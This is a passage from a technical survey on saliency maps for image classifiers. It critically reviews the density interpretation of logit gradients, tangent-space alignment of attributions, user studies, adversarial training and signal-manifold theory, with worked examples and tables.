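If the gradient of a single logit can be anything, it is puzzling that it often picks out recognisable parts of an object. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts from an idea that Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) developed in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. A classifier's logits can also define a joint probability density over images and classes:

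$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Dividing $p(x, c)$ by its sum over all classes gives the softmax formula again, so this is another interpretation of the same network. In this interpretation, the function $g$ affects how likely the image itself is, but not how likely each class is for a given image.

If all $K$ classes are equally common, the density of images within class $c$ is $p(x \mid c) = K \exp S_c(x) / Z$. Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes the constants:

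$$\nabla \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla S_c(x)$$

The input gradient for "dog" is therefore the direction that most quickly makes an image more probable as a picture of a dog, under the network's implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look structured because this implicit density resembles the real one. A change that makes a real photograph more doglike involves ears and fur, so the gradient of a realistic density should show them.

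Ordinary training does not require such a resemblance, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to train for it explicitly. Their CIFAR-10 network learned to model both the images and the labels. It could generate new pictures, and its accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

### The score-matching experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the hypothesis by making the implicit density more or less realistic and looking at what happened to the gradients. To make it more realistic, they used score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. "Score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log density. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between the model's score and the real one:

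$$J = \mathbb{E}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\nabla S_c(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid c)\big\|^2$$

Nobody knows the real score of natural images, but integration by parts turns $J$ into an expression without it, up to a constant:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla S_c(x)\|^2\right] + \text{const}$$

The first term is more negative when the logit curves downwards more sharply around real images, and the second is smaller when the gradient at those images is smaller. When both terms are low, real images lie near peaks of the density.

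The sum of second derivatives takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret approximate it by adding a little noise $v$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the image and measuring the scaled average change in the logit, $\tfrac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[S_c(x + v) - S_c(x)]$. They also penalise extreme values of the sum. Without this penalty, training collapses because the density can form an infinitely sharp spike at each training image.

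They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has small colour photographs in 100 classes. One used score matching. Another, "anti-score-matching", pushed the curvature the other way to make the density less realistic. A third only had a penalty on the length of the gradient. To assess each implicit density, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise a class logit, and had an independent classifier try to recognise the class of the result:

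| Network | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the networks with score matching and the gradient penalty were smoother and less noisy.

Srinivas and Fleuret judged the gradients in three ways. First, they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients in each image with the image's mean value and measured the network's accuracy. A good map ranks unimportant pixels lowest, so accuracy should stay high. The score-matched network and the one with the gradient penalty did best, and the anti-score-matched one did worst. However, the best two might cope better with altered images. Second, they therefore used each network's gradients to choose which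 pixels to remove, but always measured the accuracy of the standard network. The order was similar, and the gradients of the two regularised networks did better than the standard network's own. Third, they looked at the maps and found those from the two regularised networks the most recognisable and those from the anti-score-matched network the noisiest. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

Better predictions do not guarantee better gradients. The anti-score-matched network classified more photographs correctly than the score-matched one, but its gradients were worse on every measure.

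Support for the density hypothesis is weaker. Score matching also penalises large gradients, and the penalty alone worked about as well, so smoothness could explain much of the improvement. The second test is ambiguous too, because if another network's gradients score higher than the network's own, the test may favour maps that mark the object, whichever classifier they come from. An edge detector also did well when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first.

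The results also depend heavily on the training parameters. In a search over two of them, one score-matched network reached 75.37% accuracy and had 85.64% of its generated images recognised, so the loss of accuracy in the main experiment was partly avoidable. Another reached 71.37% accuracy but had only 40.72% of its images recognised. Because the results vary this much, the gap between 80.07% and 72.75% in the table means little.

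The hypothesis also has trouble explaining standard networks. Srinivas and Fleuret found that their standard network assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, which a realistic density would not do. Srinivas and other colleagues later compared input gradients with scores estimated by diffusion models. The gradients of classifiers trained to be robust to small changes resembled these scores, but those of standard classifiers looked quite different. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why a standard network would learn a realistic density.

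They nevertheless advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, or at least against using them without score-matched or gradient-penalised networks. The advice against logit gradients follows from the shift argument and doesn't depend on the density hypothesis. The advice to use particular networks is less convincing, because someone who has to explain a network already in use can't replace it. Logit differences remove the ambiguity without retraining.

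### Deletion tests on logits

The density reading also changes what a deletion test measures. If $v$ is the change that deletes some pixels, then

$$S_c(x + v) - S_c(x) = \log \frac{p(x + v \mid c)}{p(x \mid c)}.$$

A fall in the logit for "dog" therefore measures how much less probable the altered image is as a picture of a dog under the implicit density. The probability that the classifier assigns to "dog" need not fall too. Suppose the logits for "dog" and "cat" are 5 and 3, so the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If blanking out a patch lowers the logits to 4 and 2, the logit for "dog" falls by 1 but its probability stays at 0.88. Conversely, an oval patch that raises the logit for "balloon" can lower the probability of "dog" without changing its logit.

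Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise measuring the change in probability or in classification accuracy. The deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues already use probabilities, but practice still varies. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) measures the drop in the class logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* records the probability instead, because adding a constant to every logit would change the class logit but not the model's behaviour.

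Probabilities can also understate the effect of a deletion. If deleting a patch cuts the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 10 logits to 5, the probability of "dog" only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993. Accuracy is even coarser because it changes only when the predicted class changes, so it needs many images. When there is one obvious competing class, the difference between the two logits reflects the full loss and is still unaffected by $g$.

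## Alignment with the tangent space as a criterion

Correct predictions on realistic images determine only the part of a gradient that lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues propose judging an attribution map by how much of it lies in this space. They hypothesized in 2022 that gradient-based attributions are "more structured and explanatory" the more closely they align with it.

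The reasoning is that a map in the tangent space marks things in the image that could realistically vary, while a map perpendicular to that space points towards unrealistic images and would be hard for people to understand. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly argue that if images fill a thin band of even density around the manifold, the gradient of a realistic log density lies in the tangent space.

The 2022 paper also makes a stronger claim, that alignment is necessary for "meaningful" explanations. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, Bordt and colleagues weaken this claim considerably by dropping the word "necessary" and replacing "meaningful" with "perceptually-aligned". A map is perceptually aligned if people can see a sensible pattern in it, which an experimenter can test by asking them. Whether a map is meaningful depends on what the explanation is for. The experiments are mostly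 about visible patterns, so they support the 2023 wording better.

### The measure and its random baseline

The measure is the fraction in tangent space, $\|\mathrm{proj}\,e\| / \|e\|$, which is the cosine of the angle between the attribution $e$ and the tangent space. The three classifiers that agree whenever $x_1 = x_2$ show what it picks up:

| Score | Gradient | Length of gradient | Length of projection | Fraction |
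|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_A$ | $(1, 1)$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| $S_B$ | $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| $S_C$ | $(5, -3)$ | 5.83 | 1.41 | 0.24 |

The projections are identical, so the fractions differ only because the off-manifold parts have different lengths. All three classifiers make the same predictions on the data, so accuracy can't guarantee alignment. Bordt and colleagues prove that this also holds for a simple neural network.

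The baseline is the fraction for a random vector, which is roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a $k$-dimensional manifold and $d$ pixel values. In the two-pixel example the baseline is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, so the gradient of $S_B$ does no better than a random direction. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}024$, the baseline is about 0.1. Bordt and colleagues would call an attribution systematically related to the manifold only if its average fraction is significantly higher than this baseline.

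An attribution can have a clearly higher fraction than a random vector and still point mostly off the manifold. On the dataset with these dimensions, the input gradient of a standard network has an average fraction of 0.31. The squared lengths of a vector's tangent and orthogonal components add up to its total squared length, so a vector with a fraction of 0.31 has only about 10% of its squared length in the tangent space and makes an angle of 72° with that space.

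Some papers report the square of the fraction, which must be compared with a different random value. *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that IG with common baseline images was far below random on CIFAR-10. This may be an artefact, because the paper compares squared fractions with $\sqrt{k/d}$, about 0.22, instead of $k/d$, about 0.05.

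### Getting the tangent space from an autoencoder

Bordt and colleagues get the tangent space from the derivatives of a decoder, as Anders and colleagues do for CIFAR-10. If the decoder $D$ turns a code $z$ of $k$ numbers into an image, the $k$ directions $\partial D / \partial z_j$ span the tangent space at $D(z)$. For the circle of radius 1, the decoder is $D(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$ and its derivative is $(-\sin z, \cos z)$. At the point $(0.6, 0.8)$, the derivative is $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the tangent direction we used earlier.

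They used decoders in two ways. In the generative approach, they built a new dataset whose manifold they knew completely:

1. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, with codes of ten numbers. The training of such an autoencoder ensures that random codes also decode to plausible images.
2. They trained a labelling network to recover the original labels from the codes and the reconstructed images. It was right for 96% of the test images.
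3. They drew new random codes, decoded them and labelled the results. To get rid of ambiguous digits, they kept each image with a probability equal to the square of the labelling network's confidence.
4. They trained the classifier that they wanted to explain on these generated digits. It reached more than 99% test accuracy.

Every image in this dataset lies exactly on the decoder's surface, so its tangent space is exact too.

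Decoding random codes with a small autoencoder does not produce realistic photographs or medical scans. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the reconstructive approach, in which they passed the original images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions, with the original labels, as the dataset.

Both approaches need $k$ to be much smaller than $d$. If $k$ equals $d$, every direction is a tangent direction and every attribution scores 1, including random noise. At $k = d/2$, noise still scores 0.71. The autoencoders that produce the most realistic images use codes almost as large as the images, so they don't meet this requirement. With short codes, the measure can be used to distinguish an attribution from noise, but the images are blurrier.

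The reconstructive approach is also inexact. The reconstructed images lie on the decoder's surface but may occupy only part of it. The codes for CIFAR-10 have 144 numbers, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated that the dataset has 13 to 26 dimensions. The decoder's tangent space therefore probably includes many directions in which real photographs do not vary.

### Six datasets and four attribution methods

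Bordt and colleagues measured the fraction for the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and Input × Gradient. In the table, $\sqrt{k/d}$ follows from the sizes that they report:

| Dataset | Approach | $d$ | $k$ | $\sqrt{k/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 (generated digits) | Generative | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 (the same digits, enlarged) | Generative | 65,536 | 10 | 0.012 |
| EMNIST128 (handwritten letters and digits) | Reconstructive | 16,384 | Not stated | Not stated |
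| CIFAR-10 | Reconstructive | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | Reconstructive | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
| Retinal photographs (diabetic retinopathy) | Reconstructive | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

They report that all four methods were well above random on all six datasets and that the gradient was the least aligned. Input × Gradient was the most aligned on MNIST32, where it averaged 0.40, and on CIFAR-10, while SmoothGrad was the most aligned on EMNIST128 and both medical datasets.

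The result for the pneumonia X-rays is less certain than the summary suggests. Bordt and colleagues give a baseline of 0.20, but the sizes they report imply 0.35. Their figure would be correct if they had stored each greyscale X-ray as a three-channel colour image, which would triple $d$. If 0.35 is correct, the finding does not hold for this dataset, because the fractions they plot reach only about 0.40.

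They also write that SmoothGrad beat the gradient on every dataset, but then that it did not on MNIST32. They repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, with a new autoencoder, dataset and classifier each time. The methods ranked in the same order in nine runs, and in the tenth, no method beat the gradient.

To find out why the order of the methods varies between datasets, Bordt and colleagues enlarged the MNIST32 digits to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolating between neighbouring pixels. The manifold still had ten dimensions, but the space around it had 64 times as many as before, and the baseline fell to an eighth. All the fractions fell, and SmoothGrad now scored higher than the gradient. They conclude that the order is related to the dimension of the problem, and conjecture that alignment gets harder as $\sqrt{k/d}$ shrinks.

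The experiment can't isolate the effect of dimension, though, because the classifier also changed, from a small convolutional network to a ResNet-18. Interpolation also means that neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit always have similar values, so any speckle in a map is off-manifold. SmoothGrad may have moved ahead only because it removes speckle.

### The user study

Because the hypothesis concerns what people see in a map, Bordt and colleagues surveyed 30 students, most of whom had no experience of machine learning. The researchers did not mention explanations or manifolds to them. The students saw two images at a time and either chose one or answered that the two were similar.

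| Comparison | Average fractions | Chose the less aligned image | Chose the more aligned image | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: gradient or Input × Gradient | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| MNIST32: off-manifold or tangential part of one attribution | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| MNIST32: two attributions for the same digit | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

In the CIFAR-10 task, participants judged which image better highlighted the object. In the other two tasks, they judged which image was more structured, and the instructions illustrated "structured" with a letter A next to a scatter of random dots. All three preferences were statistically significant ($p < 0.01$).

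Alignment may not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Input × Gradient also differs from the gradient in other ways. It multiplies the gradient by the image, so participants might have preferred it even if the classifier had had random weights. The 300 answers also came from only 15 pairs of images, so we can't tell how well the result carries over to other images.

The second task had the clearest outcome but was the least informative, because participants only confirmed that strokes look more structured than scattered spots. The tangential part of an attribution is a combination of realistic changes to a digit, so it consists of smooth, stroke-like shapes. The off-manifold part is the remainder, which looks like scattered spots in the published examples.

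The third task is the best test of the hypothesis as stated, because it compared randomly chosen attributions that were for the same digit and had only moderately different fractions. Participants preferred the more aligned attribution in 315 of 600 cases and the less aligned one in 143. This is good evidence that people tend to see more structure in better-aligned maps, at least for digits.

None of the tasks tested whether the maps explained anything. The CIFAR-10 question about highlighting the object came closest, but a classifier may rely on something other than the object. Colin and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to predict a classifier's output after studying its maps, would have been a much harder test.

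### A pixel ranking that ignores the classifier

Bordt and colleagues also compared alignment with the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), in which a new network has to learn the task from images without their top-ranked pixels. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient was the most aligned of the four methods and also did best in ROAR. They explain this by using the tangent space itself to rank pixels. A change to pixel $i$ alone is a vector with a 1 in that place and zeros elsewhere, and its fraction in the tangent space is

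$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_j)_i^2},$$

where $(u_j)_i$ is the value at pixel $i$ of the $j$-th unit vector that spans the space. On the circle at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the two coordinates have $\tau = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.6$, because a small step along the circle changes the first coordinate more than the second. In a picture of a digit, $\tau$ is high where strokes would move if the writing changed a little, and close to 0 in the corners.

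This ranking beat all four attribution methods in ROAR, even though it doesn't use the classifier, just as an edge detector doesn't. On MNIST32 only the digit varies, and the digit determines the class, so the pixels that vary most also contain the most information about the class, which is what ROAR measures. This result explains why alignment and ROAR agree on this dataset, but it isn't evidence that aligned maps describe the classifier.

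As Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, the agreement breaks down when an image contains an object that is irrelevant to the class. Their example, BlockMNIST, isn't ideal because its null block looks the same in every image and small realistic changes don't affect it. A better example would be two handwritten digits side by side, where only the left digit determines the class. The right digit varies just as much, so its pixels have equally high values of $\tau$, but removing them would not lower the accuracy of a retrained network. Srinivas and colleagues therefore replace the data manifold with a "signal manifold", which leaves out the parts of an image that are independent of the class.

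### Why alignment is not sufficient

A random vector from the tangent space has a tangent-space fraction of 1 and even looks structured, regardless of the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore want explanations to pass sanity checks as well.

The structured appearance of a projected map reveals little about the classifier. The projection is the sum of the patterns $u_j$ that span the tangent space, each multiplied by a weight $e \cdot u_j$. The patterns come from the decoder, and the classifier influences only the weights. On MNIST32 there are ten weights for a map of 1,024 pixels. Any ten weights produce a picture made of pen strokes, because the decoder has learned handwriting.

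The weights can still contain real information. In the tangential part of an attribution for a 3, scores were negative where extra strokes would turn it into an 8, which makes sense for a classifier that has to tell the two apart. The random tangent vectors that Bordt and colleagues show for comparison do not single out relevant regions this way. But they judged this by eye, with the same risk of favouring maps that match our expectations.

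Multiplying by the image can raise the fraction even for random noise, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose, as a simplification, that every tangent direction at some digit changes only the same 160 of its 1,024 pixels, and that multiplying by the image keeps those 160 and sets the rest to zero. The multiplication then raises the fraction for random noise from $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.10$ to $\sqrt{10/160} = 0.25$. In real digits, tangent directions can also change black pixels, since strokes can move into black areas. Still, $\sqrt{k/d}$ is too low a threshold for Input × Gradient and for IG with a black baseline image. Random noise multiplied by the same image would be a fairer comparison.

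Simpson and colleagues optimise the fraction directly by searching for the IG baseline image that minimises the off-manifold part of the map. In their examples from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FER2013 (a set of face photographs), the squared fraction exceeds 0.91, compared with 0.06 to 0.24 for an all-zero baseline. They consider the resulting maps clearer but did not test whether the maps describe the classifier any better.

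There is reason to doubt that they do. Take $S_C = 5x_1 - 3x_2$ at the image $(1, 1)$ and use $(0.98,\ 1.033)$ as the baseline. The IG scores are

$$0.02 \times 5 = 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad (-0.033) \times (-3) \approx 0.1.$$

The map $(0.1, 0.1)$ has a fraction of 1 and satisfies completeness. But it gives the two pixels equal credit in a classifier that treats them in opposite ways, and it does so only because we chose the baseline to make the credit equal. We can do the same for a deep network wherever no derivative is zero. When the baseline is close enough to the image, IG for each pixel is approximately the difference between the image and the baseline times the derivative at that pixel, so we can choose the differences to produce any map. Simpson and colleagues' definition restricts the baseline to the data manifold, which would exclude the baseline we chose, but only if the search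 enforces the restriction.

Experiments that change the classifier instead of the baseline give more encouraging evidence. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the same fraction for two face recognition networks, taking the tangent space from the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The standard networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above random. They then fine-tuned the networks with an extra term that rewards alignment, and the gradients looked more meaningful as the fraction rose. This supports the hypothesis better than a comparison between attribution methods does, because the attribution method stayed the same.

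They also had a test that doesn't depend on anyone's eye. A model inversion attack uses a classifier's gradients to reconstruct a face that represents one of the people it can recognise:

| Fraction in tangent space | Accuracy of the classifier | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Up to a fraction of 0.34, the attack worked slightly better even though the classifier got worse. This suggests the aligned gradients contained more usable information about each person's face and didn't just look better. But the gain is only three percentage points and disappears at the highest fraction. The attack also searches only among faces that a generator can produce, so it can't show whether the gradients describe the classifier's response to other images.

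### Is alignment necessary?

Off-manifold sensitivity is part of a classifier's real behaviour. Suppose a faulty camera makes the first pixel 0.2 too bright. $S_A$ rises by 0.2, $S_B$ by 0.4 and $S_C$ by 1.0. The gradients predict all three changes exactly, even for $S_C$, whose fraction is only 0.24. The projected gradient is $(1, 1)$ for every classifier, so it predicts a rise of 0.2 each time. An engineer who wanted to know which classifier the fault affects least would need the part of the gradient that the projection discards. So would anyone studying adversarial images, which often differ from real ones in ways that no camera would produce.

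Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that attributions with no meaningful relationship to the data are not explanations, "even if they were highly salient to the model". In their view, an explanation has to reflect both the model and the data. A network's gradient may contain a large remnant of its random starting weights, and seeing that remnant doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which features of an X-ray counted towards a diagnosis.

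This is a good answer for the doctor, but it makes alignment necessary partly by definition. If only patterns that relate to realistic changes count as explanations, no experiment could show that alignment is unnecessary. The engineer with the faulty camera has a different question, which the off-manifold part answers. Whether alignment is necessary therefore depends on whether the user wants to know about realistic changes or about any change that might occur.

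The reply also assumes that what lies off the manifold looks like noise, which was true of the MNIST32 examples but need not be true in general. For example, every training image of one class might have an identical white square in the corner that images of the other classes lack. No small realistic change affects the square, so every tangent vector is zero there, and a map that marks only the square has a fraction of 0. The map is still easy to read, and if the classifier relies on the square, it is also correct and useful to someone looking for shortcuts. It would then be an exception to the weaker hypothesis as well, because it is structured and explanatory but not aligned.

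Measured alignment might differ because an autoencoder tends to smooth over the gap between images with and without the square. Its tangent space might then include a direction in which the square fades. If the square varied in brightness, the true tangent space would include such a direction too. But a criterion is flawed if it rejects a correct map because the shortcut is too uniform.

The tangent space at an image covers only small changes to that image. The input gradient also concerns small changes, so it makes sense to compare the two. A contribution score compares the image with a baseline that may be far away, such as an all-black image or the same photograph with part of it removed. The criterion is therefore more convincing for sensitivity maps than for contribution maps.

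Two of the four researchers have since set stricter requirements for explanations. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic, a simple summary of a complicated function, much as a mean summarises a dataset. Such a summary needs separate evidence that it is faithful or useful. It also needs a clear interpretation, meaning that users know which question it answers. They argue that feature attributions mostly lack one, because methods that are all meant to show which features matter give very different results.

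By that standard, a high fraction in tangent space doesn't make a map an explanation. The projected gradient fares better than most maps because it measures something specific, namely how the logit responds to small realistic changes to the image. It does this equally well whether the original gradient had a fraction of 0.9 or 0.2. A low fraction is therefore a reason to project the gradient or ask a different question, rather than a sign that the classifier can't be explained.

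### How much errors in the autoencoder matter

A decoder's tangent space matches that of the true image manifold only under strong assumptions, which Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) state as the "perfect autoencoder" assumption in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. The autoencoder must reconstruct every realistic image exactly, the decoder must produce all the realistic images and no others, and the decoder's $k$ derivatives must point in independent directions. If the decoder ignores one of the numbers in the code, for example, the third condition fails and the manifold has fewer than $k$ dimensions.

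Bordt and colleagues avoid the first problem by replacing the images with the decoder's reconstructions, so that the tangent spaces belong to the images the classifier receives. However, the results then apply only to classifiers of reconstructed images, and these images may lack the fine texture that a classifier of real photographs would use.

Someone evaluating a classifier of real images can't make this exchange, and small errors in the estimated tangent space can matter. Suppose the manifold is a curve and the estimated tangent direction is off by 10°. An attribution along the curve still scores $\cos 10° \approx 0.98$. One at right angles to the curve should score 0 but can score up to $\sin 10° \approx 0.17$, which is more than the random baseline on MNIST32. Such errors barely affect high fractions, but they make low ones hard to interpret, and most of the measured fractions are low.

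The errors may also favour some maps over others. An autoencoder with a short code loses fine detail first. For example, an early sign of diabetic retinopathy is a scattering of tiny red dots on the retina. If the autoencoder blurs them away, its tangent space has no direction that adds or removes a dot, and a map that correctly marks the dots counts as off-manifold.

The design of the autoencoders for the medical images makes this more likely. They are convolutional, and their codes contain eight numbers for every patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Each number mainly affects the area around its patch, so the tangent space consists largely of simple local patterns. A map could therefore get a high fraction by being smooth, whether or not it has anything to do with lungs or retinas. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad was the most aligned method on both medical datasets. Song and colleagues found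 a similar bias in ROAR, where smoothing a map with a simple filter usually improved its result. Measuring the fraction for blurred random noise would show how much of the score comes from smoothness alone.

Kim, Lim and colleagues report that imperfect autoencoders are still useful in practice, but they use the autoencoders to generate plausible images between a baseline and the image being explained. That task is less demanding than measuring an angle, because an autoencoder can produce convincing images and still be wrong about the directions in which a particular real image can vary.

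## Which classifiers have gradients aligned with the data

Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space changes the map but not the classifier. One can instead train a classifier whose gradient lies closer to the tangent space from the start. Adversarial training often has this effect, although researchers developed it to protect classifiers against images with small changes that cause mistakes. It searches for the worst small change $\delta$ to each training image, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\ell$ on the changed image:

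$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ can apply to the total length of the change (an $\ell_2$ attack) or to the change in each pixel value (an $\ell_\infty$ attack).

Bordt and colleagues used $\ell_2$ attacks for adversarial training. On MNIST32, the average fraction of the input gradient in tangent space was 0.68 for the adversarially trained network and 0.31 for the standard network, while the fraction for a random vector was about 0.1. They report that adversarial training increased the fraction on every dataset.

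They also measured the fraction during training. At the start, when the weights were random, it was no higher than for a random vector. It rose rapidly in the early steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training avoided this decline.

The gradients also reflected some of the manifold's structure when the network was trained on random labels, so a fraction above the random baseline is not evidence that a network has learned how images relate to their classes.

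### Perfect accuracy without alignment

Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can classify new data without error and still have a gradient at right angles to the tangent space for almost half of that data. In their two-dimensional construction, the data lie on the outline of a square, with $x_1$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the sign of $x_1$ determines the class. They leave a small gap around $x_1 = 0$ and round off the corners to make the curve smooth.

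The classifier is a maximum-margin network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs, as in Shah and colleagues' theorem about feature leakage. Its gradient at every data point is $(c, 0)$, with $c$ close to $\tfrac12$. This gradient is parallel to the top and bottom sides of the square, where the fraction is therefore 1, and perpendicular to the left and right sides, where it is 0. Each case covers more than 49% of the data if the gap and the rounded corners are small enough. In higher dimensions, the curve follows the edges of a hypercube, and half its length is parallel to the first axis.

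The theorem shows that good predictions do not guarantee alignment. The example also counts against the claim that alignment is necessary for a meaningful explanation. The first coordinate alone determines the class, and at every point the gradient marks only that coordinate. This is a good explanation even on the left side of the square, where the fraction is 0.

### Robustness off the manifold

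Srinivas and colleagues asked what kind of classifier does have aligned gradients. They wanted to explain three observations that go by the name of perceptually aligned gradients:

- The gradients of robust classifiers highlight recognisable parts of the object.
- Following such a gradient step by step produces crude pictures of a class.
- SmoothGrad, in effect the gradient of a blurred and therefore more robust classifier, gives sharper maps than the ordinary gradient.

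*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) uses a classifier's gradients to steer an image generator towards a class. For this purpose, the gradients should change gradually from step to step. On face photographs, a robust classifier's gradients changed gradually, while a standard classifier's were unstable and uninformative.

The explanation that Srinivas and colleagues propose is relative off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output responds little to changes that lead off the manifold. Let $u$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be what remains after subtracting its projection onto the tangent space. The off-manifold share of the response is

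$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2}.$$

For small noise, $f(x + u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot u$. The average of $(\nabla f \cdot u)^2$ is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between directions. The off-manifold noise only meets the off-manifold part of the gradient, so the numerator is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The variance cancels:

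$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2} = 1 - \varphi^2,$$

where $\varphi$ is the fraction in tangent space. Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment are thus the same property for small noise. For the three scores that agree whenever $x_1 = x_2$, $\rho$ is 0 for $S_A$, 0.5 for $S_B$ and 0.94 for $S_C$.

On MNIST32, off-manifold directions account for about 90% of the squared response to small noise in the standard network (a fraction of 0.31) and still account for about 54% in the adversarially trained one (a fraction of 0.68). But there are 1,014 off-manifold directions and only 10 tangent directions. Per direction, the squared response is about 87 times as large on the manifold as off it for the adversarially trained network, and about 11 times as large for the standard one.

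The equivalence may not hold for larger noise, because a step perpendicular to a curved manifold can land back on it. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of length 2 through the centre ends on the opposite side of the circle. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the result to extend to moderate noise.

### What the best possible classifier would do

The equivalence doesn't show why any classifier should be robust off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues start with the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows exactly how likely each image is within each class. If all classes are equally common, its probabilities are

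$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)}.$$

Off a thin manifold, every density in this formula is zero and the result is undefined. They therefore assume a slightly noisy version of the data that gives every point some density. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

If moving an image off the manifold lowers its probability density by the same factor in every class, each density gradient on the right-hand side contains the same off-manifold part. The probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to 1, so this part cancels and the classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues had already derived a similar cancellation.

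The result depends on the noise, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose that noiseless images have the form $(t, t)$, where $t$ is a centred pixel value, normally distributed with variance 1 around 1 for cats and around −1 for dogs. The log of the odds for "cat" is then $2t$, which $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ all compute correctly on these images. If noise moves the images perpendicular to the line $(t, t)$, the best estimate of $t$ is the average of the two pixels, so the optimal score is $x_1 + x_2$, or $S_A$. If the noise affects only the second pixel, the first still equals $t$, so the optimal score is $2x_1$, or $S_B$, whose gradient has a fraction of only 0.71 along the line. The best gradient therefore depends on the kind of noise, which cannot be determined from clean images.

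### The signal manifold

A gradient in the tangent space can still highlight the wrong object, such as the irrelevant digit in an image of two digits. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only pixels with a distribution independent of the class, and those remaining pixels are the distractor. In photographs of cats and dogs in all kinds of places, the animal would be the signal and the background the distractor. The signal manifold contains only the variation in the signal.

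They argue that the distractor's part of the density gradient, $d(x)$, is the same for every class. In the Bayes optimal gradient it contributes

$$d(x) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, d(x) = 0,$$

so the gradient marks only the signal. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

The proof requires a stronger assumption than the definition of a distractor provides. A suppressor variable, such as $x_2$ in the earlier example with $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, meets the definition, but the optimal classifier subtracts it from $x_1$, so the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is not zero. The theorem holds if the distractor is also unrelated to the signal, as a randomly chosen background would be.

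For some datasets, the split doesn't exist in any useful form. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the rest is blank, so there is nothing to leave out. When a dataset has many diverse classes, backgrounds also help identify the class. If it mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, for example, no part of the image has the same distribution for all classes. Srinivas and colleagues accept that in such cases even the optimal classifier's gradient may highlight everything and be hard to interpret.

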